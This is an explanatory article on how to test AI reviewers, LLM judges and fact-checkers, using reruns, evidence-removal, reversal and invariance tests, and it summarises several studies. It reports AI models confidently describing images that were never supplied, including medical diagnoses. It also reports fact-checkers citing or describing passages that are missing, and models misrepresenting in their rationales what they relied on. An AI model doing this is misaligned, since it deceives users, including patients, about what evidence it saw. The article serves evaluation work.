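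That gap is wide, but the artificial reviewer detected every flaw, so the gap doesn't show whether the test would pick up a system that detects one flaw in ten. The reviews changed a lot even after harmless edits, and this ordinary variation could hide such a system. Depending on the system, only 27% to 57% of the points raised in either of two reviews appeared in both. The flaws were also of mixed quality. Human annotators judged that about 90% of the edits they checked really damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed with each other only slightly. A human reviewer might not see a score of 0.807 in place of 0.907 as a flaw either, if the surrounding text still makes sense.

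The tools look better in a more recent test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), an LLM planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a typo or a flipped sign to an abstract that contradicts the paper. The researchers checked whether the review mentioned each error, rather than measuring the average change in a review. They tested twelve systems, some with a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report and some with 978 lines of instructions.

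| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

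Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with programs that check calculations. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model fine-tuned on about 79,000 conference reviews, found almost nothing, even in the field it was trained on.

The good systems did well without simply flagging everything. On unaltered astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each system's objections were clearly false, except for the two small fine-tuned systems. On machine-learning papers, the three models with the long prompt did worse, with 11.5% to 22.7% of their objections clearly false. LLMs made most of the decisions about which errors a review had found and which objections were false, and a person checked the detections for only one paper.

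AI reviewers did much better in the later study than in the one a year earlier, partly because the models improved and partly because the task became easier to pass. In the later study, an error such as a digit swap or a percentage total above 100 sits in one place, and a review gets credit for naming it. A conclusion that goes slightly beyond the results takes more reading to notice, and Dycke and Gurevych gave no direct credit for mentioning it unless it moved the averages. The two studies don't show how GPT-5.5 would have done on the 2025 papers.

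The citation errors are the most direct test of missing evidence, because each planted error misstates what another paper found, and most of the systems never opened that paper. In astrophysics, the single models found between 4% and 22% of these errors, while Skepthical, which always retrieves and reads the cited paper, found 47%. In machine learning, Claude and GPT-5.5 with the long prompt each found 58% without reading the sources, slightly more than Skepthical's 53%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the machine-learning literature well enough to spot many false citations from memory. Memory doesn't help when a paper cites something recent or obscure, and the author can't tell from the review whether the system read the source or relied on memory.

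A tool that can retrieve evidence may not do so. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, never retrieved a cited paper during the astrophysics runs, even with the long prompt. But it wrote and ran its own calculations, and found 91% of the numerical errors in those runs, more than any other system.

### Images

An AI image reader can end up without an image because an upload fails or someone forgets the attachment. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by writing 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sending them with no image and no mention that one was missing.

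The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage, and count one only if the response contains no expression of doubt and no mention of an assumption. When the researchers added instructions like those testers commonly use with image benchmarks, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

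The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, again without supplying the image, and repeated each question 200 times with different seeds. The diagnoses varied widely. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but most responses named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Repeating the question exposes the error well because a patient's condition doesn't change between runs. But a patient whose photo failed to upload would normally ask only once, and would see a single confident diagnosis.

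The second part of the study tested four models on six existing benchmarks with known answers, both with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Some of that is luck. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, and random guessing gets half of those right on average. A model with 75% accuracy that switched to guessing would therefore keep two thirds of its accuracy. The researchers also published the number of questions three models answered correctly without images, and the table below gives those counts as percentages. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy with the images and the second is accuracy without them.

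| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5%, 43.8% | 65.5%, 43.9% | 76.0%, 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5%, 44.9% | 65.9%, 49.2% | 68.0%, 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8%, 32.1% | 77.8%, 37.9% | 81.0%, 44.6% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% | 25% |

Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA. Guessing would score 20%, and after subtracting that from its scores with and without images, it kept 57%. That is still a lot for a test about microscope images, but less than the 71% suggests. Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on these benchmarks. On two of them it gained more from the images than it had scored without them, which doesn't fit the researchers' claim that the opposite held for every model and benchmark. The counts come from a separate step of the study, so the settings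 may have differed.

All three models still scored well above chance, so they were using other clues. A question's wording or a patient's history can give a lot away. Some questions had probably been in the training data, since just mentioning the benchmark's name raised accuracy. To test how much such clues can help, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the text of a public chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat every leading image model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays.

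GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table when the prompt said that there was no image and asked for its best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23, better in 5 and the same in 2. The researchers suggest that a model that acts as if it can see an image picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. They describe this as an inference, and there may be a more ordinary explanation, for example that a model told to guess puts less effort into its answer. Either way, a tester who tells the model that the image is missing will underestimate how well it can do when the prompt doesn't mention this.

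Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models got right without the image. On the three benchmarks in the table, this left 23% to 26% of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below random guessing.

A score below chance suggests that the cleaning removes too much. If three models guess at random on five-option questions, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them, so the method throws out many questions that do need the image. In the remaining questions, the text led all the models to a wrong answer, which makes these questions unusually hard. The researchers therefore advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute, and use them only to compare models that took part in the cleaning. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

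For tools already in use, the paper describes a different remedy, taken from a companion study of heart imaging. A supervising program compares each model's answer with the one it gives without the image, and treats similar answers as a warning sign. On their own, the models described missing images about as often as the leading models did. The combined system never did, and its diagnoses remained as accurate as before.

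## What does a verdict's response to removal prove?

If the fact-checker still returns "supported" after the tester deletes passage 7, it may be ignoring its evidence, but there are less troubling explanations. A changed verdict is ambiguous too, because a tool can change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the missing date.

### Four reasons for an unchanged verdict

The verdict on the bridge could stay the same because:

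1. Another passage still supports the claim. In a less tidy set of passages, one about tolls might mention the bridge's 75th anniversary in 2007, which is enough to work out 1932.
2. The model learned the opening date in training and answers from memory.
3. The wording of the claim gives the answer away. If most of the claims with a specific year in the tool's training data were true, the tool may have learned to return "supported" for any claim that contains a year.
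4. The tool never used the passages, so it would have returned "supported" whatever passage 7 contained.

If the removal leaves some evidence behind, the test is flawed and the tool is right to keep its verdict. Answering from memory is a fault only where the tool must judge by the file alone, but relying on the claim's wording or ignoring the passages is always a fault, because the tool would treat a false claim the same way.

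A tool that never uses its passages must get its verdict from something else, such as memory, the wording or a default label. One tool might use passage 7 when it is present and fall back on memory only when it is missing. Another might answer from memory both times. The two tools differ only before the deletion, and both return "supported" after it, so deleting passage 7 can't tell them apart.

Deng and colleagues recorded which of a model's neurons (internal units) were most active when it checked claims against supplied text, and which were most active when it had only the claim. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. They take the neurons outside the overlap as a sign that knowledge stored in the model's parameters can compete with the evidence. But they told the model to use only the text when it had the text, and to rely on its own knowledge when it didn't, so some of the difference may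 come from the instructions. They concede that leftover evidence makes it hard to separate checking from recall.

### Labels from half the input

Researchers have argued since 2018 about a similar problem in natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that Kohli gave to nine judges. The first sentence, the premise, corresponds to the fact-checker's passages, and the second, the hypothesis, corresponds to the claim. The labels are "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis), "contradiction" and "neutral".

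Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model that saw only the hypotheses. Without the premises, it should have had little basis for choosing a label, but on six of ten datasets it clearly did better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

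Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced much of this to how people had written the sentences. The creators of SNLI showed paid workers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers took shortcuts, such as using "not" to make a sentence false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false sentence is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" also tended to signal a contradiction, while longer sentences were more often neutral. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis got 67.0% of SNLI right.

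Some correct guesses of this kind come from background knowledge about the world, which Poliak and colleagues distinguish from statistical quirks of a dataset. A model can recognize "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" as true because it has learned some biology. For the bamboo sentence, the useful clue is the word "not".

Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that read both sentences. They called a pair "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier had got it right and "hard" if it hadn't. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on giveaways. The gap is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because the classifier by definition got every hard pair wrong, and a model that read both sentences but used only those giveaways would have done about as badly.

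Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They chose pairs that a simple or hypothesis-only model had labeled correctly, so the hypotheses probably contained giveaways. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, and kept the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label is "entailment". A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old label and be wrong.

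RoBERTa, a language model trained on the original pairs, mostly switched to the new label. The table covers the 300 edited SNLI pairs, 50 for each kind of change.

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
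| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

On another 300 pairs from a related task, accuracy was about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the results as consistently above 70%, but accuracy in the last row was 42%. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 56%, so chance can't explain the shortfall. The equivalent for the fact-checker would be to keep answering "not enough information" after the tester supplies a passage that proves the claim.

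Still, RoBERTa used the premise most of the time, even where it could have answered without it. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person who learns a task from examples that contain accidental hints. Without the context, that person has to rely on the hints, but with the context they may do the task properly. High accuracy on partial input is therefore a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest, but doesn't prove it.

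The same reasoning applies to an unchanged verdict, except that a removal test runs the finished tool on a shortened input. In the older method, which *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes, researchers train a new model on the shortened inputs, so the result tells us about the dataset. A removal test shows what the tool does without the evidence, but not what it does when the evidence is included.

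### Right answers from insufficient material

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) label separately whether the supplied documents are sufficient to answer the question and whether the model's answer was correct, an abstention or a hallucination. Under these labels, a verdict of "supported" with passage 7 removed is a correct answer on insufficient material. A tester who records only accuracy would count it as a success, while one who expects an abstention whenever the material is insufficient would count it as a failure.

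In this scheme, "hallucination" means a wrong answer. If the fact-checker returns "supported" and makes up a citation to passage 3, the answer still counts as correct. The scheme helps find such cases, but someone then has to read the rationales.

Correct answers without evidence also affect what a model learns. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses an image with the best possible model that ignores it. Their average training losses differ by

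*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

where *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and *I* is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that a yes-or-no question alone makes "yes" 95% likely, and that the image always settles it. The image then adds only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" had been equally likely. Training barely penalizes a model for ignoring the image in the first case.

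This result covers ideal models, so it shows that training can allow a model to ignore the evidence, not that a particular model does. In practice, how much accuracy a model would lose by ignoring the evidence varies a lot. Across the ten kinds of image that Ahmed and colleagues tested, from chest X-rays to video frames, supplying the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. An unchanged verdict is less surprising where the evidence usually adds little.

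### Why a verdict might change

A changed verdict may reflect the lost evidence, rerun noise, or an edited input that looked strange to the model.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, encountered the last problem with models that judge pictures. Each model received a picture and a description of an action and rated how morally acceptable the action was, from 1 to 5. One action was accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger, which looks more acceptable when the picture shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place. A second model used the rationale for each rating to classify it as depending on the picture, the text or both. The researchers then replaced the picture with a gray patch, or the text with a generic placeholder, and asked for a new rating.

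The table gives the share of ratings that moved by at least one point.

| Model | Picture-based rationale, picture removed | Text-based rationale, text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.7% | 61.3% |

More than half of the ratings with picture-based rationales stayed the same when the picture was removed. Across the seven models in this test, 31% to 44% of those ratings changed, compared with 49% to 66% of the ratings with text-based rationales. Park and colleagues conclude that a rationale can make the picture seem important even when the rating depends mainly on the text.

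They also warn that gray patches and placeholders differ from the inputs a model normally receives, so a changed rating doesn't prove that the removed content caused the original one. This matters most for the right-hand column, where replacing the text removes the action itself. The model then has nothing to rate, so the rating unsurprisingly moves more often. The comparison between the columns is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

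Some of the unchanged ratings probably stayed the same by coincidence. When Gemini reasoned in writing, 83% of its ratings fell into two of the five categories, and two unrelated ratings with that distribution would match at least 35% of the time. The model that classified the rationales agreed with human annotators on only 71.5% of a sample, so some of the "picture-based" rationales may have depended on the text as well.

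Ratings with rationales based on both the picture and the text changed most often, in 65% to 79% of cases. But the researchers removed each source separately and counted a change after either removal, so these ratings had two chances to change. If GPT-5.2's two rates in the table applied independently, at least one removal would change the rating 78% of the time. Its measured rate was 70.3%, so the higher rate for ratings based on both sources doesn't show that they depend more on the evidence.

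A verdict can also depend on the evidence in the wrong way. Feng and colleagues gave a model the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise, which should be almost useless. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the remaining pairs when given the extra word. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. Deleting "camera" would change this verdict, even though the word doesn't contradict crying.

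They also made an artificial dataset by replacing each premise with the name of the correct label. A model can score 100% on this dataset by copying the premise, but no model can beat chance without it. A model that copies the premise would therefore pass a deletion test without comparing the two sentences.

The fact-checker could have a similar fault if it returned "supported" whenever one passage contained both "opened" and "1932". Deleting passage 7 would correctly change its verdict to "not enough information". But the tool would also return "supported" for a passage saying that the bridge had still not opened in 1932.

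### Descriptions of missing material

The clearest sign of fabrication is in the rationale. Suppose that the tester deletes passage 7 and renumbers the rest, and the fact-checker then writes:

> Passage 7 states that the bridge opened on 19 March 1932.

No passage now gives that date, so the statement about the input is false, even though the date is right. The tester can confirm this by reading the remaining passages, without working out why the verdict changed or stayed the same. If the tool had written that the passages don't give a date but the bridge is known to have opened in 1932, it would still have used memory, but it would not have made anything up about its input.

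A false description also casts some doubt on the tool's earlier rationale. When passage 7 was present, the same sentence was accurate, and a reader would assume that the date came from the passage. But the tool also produced the sentence without the passage, so the accurate version is weaker evidence that the tool had read the passage.

A model can describe evidence it never received, as in the *Mirage* tests with missing images. Ahmed and colleagues extended this kind of test to blank images, images of the right kind but the wrong subject, and images of an unrelated kind. They counted every response that asserted the missing subject as a mirage. The original versions of ten base models produced mirages in 45% to 88% of responses.

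That range covers more than false descriptions, though. A response also counted as a mirage if it answered the question without mentioning the problem or describing the wrong image. A bare "yes" might be a guess from the question's wording. Responses to mismatched images were also harder to score. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images of the right kind, but on only 13 of 140 responses to blank ones. Deleting the evidence makes a false description easier to recognize than replacing it with something similar.

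For text, software can check whether each quotation appears in the input and whether each cited passage exists. But a quotation or citation that fails the check isn't always invented. *GANDR* (2026) compares systems that answer legal questions and cite rules by an identifier. Stricter scoring of the citations lowered the results of four systems by 17 to 37 percentage points, for different reasons. One system mostly made up rule identifiers. Another mostly damaged them by adding suffixes or brackets, and a third often used the wrong citation format even when its answer was right. The fourth had formatting problems and also cited some rules from outside the eight passages it had retrieved. Only the made-up identifiers and the rules from outside the passages resemble the false statement about passage 7.

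The tester also has to confirm that the material was missing, since a web search or an earlier turn in the same chat may have supplied it. A rationale with no false descriptions doesn't show that the tool is reliable, because a rationale such as "The evidence supports the claim" contains no details to check.

### How to tell the explanations apart

To rule out leftover evidence, the tester has to delete all the passages that settle the claim in a single run. Someone who doesn't know the answer should then try to reach a verdict from the remaining text. If that person can't, but the tool still returns "supported", leftover evidence probably doesn't explain the tool's verdict.

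A tester can rule out the model's memory as the source of a verdict by replacing "Sydney Harbour Bridge" with a made-up name, "Velmarch Bridge", in the claim and in all the passages. The model can't have learned when the Velmarch Bridge opened. The correct verdict is still "supported" with passage 7 in place, but the tool should abstain without it.

A tester who runs both versions on many claims can estimate how much memory contributes. Suppose that 40 of 100 verdicts survive the deletion when the names are real, and 12 of 100 when they are made up. Memory then probably accounts for about 28 of the 40, and the other 12 probably come from the wording of the claims, a default label or chance. This assumes that the name is the only relevant difference. An unfamiliar name might also make a tool more cautious, so abstaining on claims with made-up names doesn't show that the tool will abstain on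 claims about famous bridges.

Reversing the evidence tests whether the tool uses the passages when they are present. The tester changes the date in passage 7 to 19 March 1934 instead of deleting the passage, and also changes any other text that implies 1932. The correct verdict is then "refuted". Srikanth and Rudinger did something similar with their premises. Reversal avoids gaps and placeholders, and a tool can't pass by abstaining on everything. Reversal would also expose the tool that only looks for "opened" and "1932" in the same passage if the new text said that the bridge "had still not opened in 1932".

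With a famous bridge, a reversed date can conflict with what the model has learned. The fact-checker might return "supported" and explain that passage 7 gives 1934 but the bridge really opened in 1932. That verdict breaks a rule to judge by the file alone, but the explanation shows that the tool read the passage. Using the invented bridge removes the conflict because the model has learned no date for it.

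The tester can check for giveaway wording by rewording the claim without changing the correct verdict. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does something similar with judges that look for the error in a record of an AI system's actions. It moves one cue and leaves the error in place, so a changed answer suggests that the cue influenced the judge. For the fact-checker, the tester could reword the claim as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge did not open until 1932". Passage 7 still supports it, but a tool that associates "not" with false claims may switch to "refuted". The tester needs the unchanged reruns here too.

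The table shows the verdicts to expect if a single explanation accounts for the tool's behavior.

| Why the verdict stayed "supported" | Every passage that settles the claim deleted | The same deletion, invented bridge | Date changed to 1934, invented bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another passage supported the claim | "Not enough information" | "Not enough information" | "Refuted" |
| The model used memory when the evidence was missing | "Supported" | "Not enough information" | "Refuted" |
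| The tool used the wording when the evidence was missing | "Supported" | "Supported" | "Refuted" |
| The tool never used the passages and went by the wording | "Supported" | "Supported" | "Supported" |

A tool that always answers from memory instead of using the passages would be detected before passage 7 is removed. Even with that passage in place, it would have no basis for a verdict on the Velmarch Bridge, so it would probably abstain or guess when the correct verdict is "supported".

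## How should the two checks be combined?

A fact-checker that returns "supported" for every claim passes a repeated-input test. One that picks its labels at random can look good on a removal test because its verdict often changes after the deletion. One that abstains whenever the passage numbers have a gap passes both tests, but it would also abstain if the tester deleted an irrelevant passage, such as the one about repainting. To catch all three, the tester needs to run plain reruns, irrelevant deletions and key deletions on the same cases.

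### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a judge by two probabilities. If *J*(*x*) is its verdict on input *x*, and *T* is an edit, then

*S* = P(*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)), for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged

*R* = P(*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)), for edits that change the correct verdict

*S* measures invariance and *R* measures sensitivity. For the fact-checker, deleting the passage about repainting counts towards *S*, and deleting passage 7 counts towards *R*. A plain rerun is the limiting case of *S*, in which the edit changes nothing. A perfect judge scores 1 on both.

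A tool that always gives the same verdict scores (1, 0), and a tool that changes its verdict after any edit scores (0, 1). Both average 0.5, so the average doesn't distinguish them. A tool that picks one of three labels at random scores about (0.33, 0.67). Its *R* might look decent, but harmless edits change its verdict just as often.

A pass mark on the lower of the two values would reject both of the extreme tools, because that value is 0 for each of them. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. But a single number doesn't show which fault a tool has. Judges at (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95) have the same average and the same minimum, yet the first misses most changes that matter and the second reacts to most changes that don't.

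*R* also counts every change of verdict, including a switch from "supported" to "refuted", so a removal test should count correct abstentions separately.

The two checks come from CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted from software testing in their 2020 paper *Beyond Accuracy*. An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't change the output, and a directional expectation test makes one that should move the output in a known direction. The researchers used tweets about airlines to try both tests on commercial programs that rate text as positive or negative. Swapping place names, such as Cuba for Canada, changed the output of Google's program in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Neither test requires anyone to label the tweets, because the tester only has to know whether and how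 the output should change.

According to Chen and colleagues, people who evaluate LLM judges adopted the invariance check but, as far as the researchers know, never measured the other half. Dycke and Gurevych came close in 2025, when they compared planted flaws with harmless edits in AI paper reviews. Reporting the two results together for each judge is new.

### What seven judges scored

Chen and colleagues tested whether LLM judges notice when a scientific claim says more than its evidence supports. One LLM edited sentences, a second from another model family checked the edits, and three people independently decided which version claimed more. People made this decision because a model could miss a real change and label it harmless. Of the 478 pairs they read, 246 with a real change and 96 with a harmless one remained. Seven LLM judges from other model families then graded the sentences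 in four domains.

A judge that reacts to smaller differences will have a higher *R* and a lower *S*, so comparing judges at their default settings would be unfair. The researchers therefore asked the judges for grades instead of labels and, for each judge, chose a cut-off between verdicts that gave an *S* of at least 0.90.

| Judge | *S* | *R* | Same grade when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
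| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | |

On average, harmless edits changed the verdict 5.5% of the time and real changes did so 31.9% of the time. The judges were responding to content, but they missed about two thirds of the real changes. A tester who only reran the judges would have ranked Claude Haiku 4.5 last, since it repeated its own grade 41% of the time at temperature 0. Yet it also detected the most real changes, and its high *R* can't be mostly noise, because harmless edits changed its verdict in only 8.3% of cases.

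The judges detected some kinds of overclaiming more than others. In the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with migraine," changing "adults" to "people" widens the scope (the cases the claim covers), while deleting "may" increases the strength (how firmly the claim is stated). *R* averaged 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, an average gap of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). It was higher for scope for all seven judges, though by only 0.003 for one of them.

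Before the experiment, the researchers predicted such a gap because a deleted hedge leaves no word to notice. That reason would also matter for removal tests, but the detailed results don't fit it well. Judges noticed the removal of a whole condition 37.9% of the time, more often than they noticed two of the four scope edits. They noticed an added intensifier such as "substantially" only 23.5% of the time, even though that word is on the page. The researchers report that another way of grouping the edits, chosen after seeing the data, explains the differences somewhat better.

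This is a recent preprint, and I know of no independent replication, so the exact values shouldn't carry much weight.

All seven judges are small or cheap models, and stronger ones might detect more. *S* may also be too high, because only three kinds of harmless edit passed the human check. The paper's abstract includes the claim that pressing a model for accuracy moves scope and strength in opposite directions, but the body lists that experiment as not yet run.

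### Reading the two results together

In the table below, a tool is stable if its verdict stays the same across reruns and after deletions of irrelevant passages. It is responsive if deleting the key passage changes its verdict much more often than deleting an irrelevant one does.

| | Responsive | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The verdict probably depends on the evidence. Next, check its accuracy and its quotations. | The tool may be using memory, the claim's wording or a default label, or some evidence may remain. Next, look for leftover evidence and repeat the test with invented names. |
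| **Unstable** | The tool uses the evidence, but chance decides close calls. Next, clarify the standard, lower the temperature or take a majority of several runs. | The tool is guessing or reacting to any edit. Next, look at the plain reruns: if they agree, the form of the edit is probably the cause. Don't rely on the verdicts meanwhile. |

Different cases can fall into different cells. For example, a fact-checker might respond to every deletion for obscure bridges and to none for famous ones, so its average *R* would describe neither group. The tester should assign individual cases to cells, as well as the tool as a whole.

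### A protocol for the fact-checker

A test with 100 claims takes 1,500 calls:

1. Choose 100 claims with known answers, for example 50 that their passages support and 50 that they refute. Mark every passage that settles each claim.
2. Make two edited copies of each case. One lacks the key passage and anything else that settles the claim. The other lacks the same number of irrelevant passages. Renumber the passages in both.
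3. Ask two people who don't know the purpose of each copy to write down its correct verdict. Repair or replace any case where they don't give the expected one.
4. Run the original and both copies five times each. Go through all 300 inputs in random order before starting the next round, so that a change in the service affects all three versions alike.
5. Compare the verdicts, then check the citations and quotations.

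Step 3 is worth doing even for the irrelevant deletions, because edits meant to be harmless often aren't. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences without changing their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In 67.4% of the first 46 padded sentences, most annotators saw a change of meaning. Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't solve this, but an automatic filter for such phrases cut the figure to 10.9%.

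For each claim, the tester can compare the five plain runs with one another (10 pairs), with the five irrelevant-deletion runs (25 pairs) and with the five key-deletion runs (25 pairs). Suppose the verdicts differ in 6%, 8% and 35% of these pairs respectively, as in the earlier example of controls. Then *S* is 0.92 and *R* is 0.35, so the tool is stable but only weakly responsive.

Five runs on each of 100 claims give an effective sample closer to 100 than to 500, so an *R* of 0.35 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.44. The protocol measures the tool as a whole, and five matching runs are too few to rule out a problem with any single claim.

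A tool that also consults a register needs a fourth version of each case, in which the register lacks an entry but the passages still settle the claim. This version tests invariance, because the correct verdict stays the same, and it adds 500 calls. For outdated citations, Shah and colleagues note that a tester needs only a table showing which documents replaced which.

The tester should save each call's exact input, model version, settings, date and raw output. Chen and colleagues add the provider to this list, because a service that resells many companies' models may send requests for the same model name to different servers. Some of those servers may run a copy with more coarsely rounded parameters, and the service may switch between servers without notice. The researchers fixed the provider and turned off automatic switching.

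The grading instructions also need a version identifier. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) turn a marking scheme into a fixed checklist and store its hash, a short code computed from the text. Any edit to the checklist changes the hash, so a tester can compare hashes to confirm that two batches used the same checklist.

The tester should set the thresholds, like the expected verdicts, before the first run. The right thresholds depend on how the tool will be used, and the numbers below are only examples.

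| Result | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| Plain runs with the correct verdict | At least 90% |
| *S* for irrelevant deletions | At least 0.90 |
| Key-deletion runs that abstain | At least 80% |
| Key-deletion runs that switch between "supported" and "refuted" | At most 2% |
| Runs that cite a passage that doesn't exist | At most 1% |

If *S* misses its threshold, the tester shouldn't interpret *R*. Chen and colleagues follow the same rule. The tester should also decide whether the measured value or the lower end of its interval must meet the threshold. With 100 claims, a tool would need to abstain in about 88% of key-deletion runs for the lower end to reach 80%.

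The full test needs repeating after any announced change to the model, the instructions or the search system. Providers also change models without announcing it, which is why Norman and colleagues, who tested their 21 judges within five weeks, describe their results as a snapshot.

The tester can catch unannounced changes to the tool by running 20 of the claims once a week and comparing each verdict with the usual verdict for that claim. If verdicts normally differ 5% of the time, four or more differences will occur by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the tester runs a full retest whenever that happens, there will be about one false alarm a year. Twenty claims will miss small changes, so a full test at fixed intervals is still worthwhile. If the developer has used the 100 claims to improve the tool, the retest needs new ones.

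### How this compares with published advice

Norman and colleagues recommend a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol for anyone about to deploy an LLM judge:

1. Report agreement with human labels after correcting for chance.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
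5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The first step would expose a judge that always gives the same verdict, because its chance-corrected agreement would be zero. Correcting for chance also makes some high agreement rates less impressive. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the human labels on MT-Bench, but its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.51. The fourth step guards against relying on a benchmark that happens to favor a particular judge. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

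The fifth step is lenient because a bias just under 0.10 still lets one position win nearly 60% of the time. The third step tests only at temperature 0, which doesn't suit a tool that normally runs at a higher temperature.

A larger gap is that none of the five steps removes the evidence, so a judge could agree with the labels for the wrong reasons. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. One picked the answer that people preferred in 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs, where guessing would get 50%. On RewardBench, another benchmark that Norman and colleagues used, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. The tester should try a similar rule on the 100 claims. If a claim's length predicts its label, the set needs different claims.

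*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) deals with reporting instead. Its five cards contain 45 questions about an LLM judge, covering its context, criteria, trial phase and final set-up, and the evaluation of its scores. Some questions cover the model's version and access date, its settings and the full prompt. Others cover whether the test set included hard cases, when the developers decided to stop adjusting the judge, how they will maintain it and what harm a wrong result could do.

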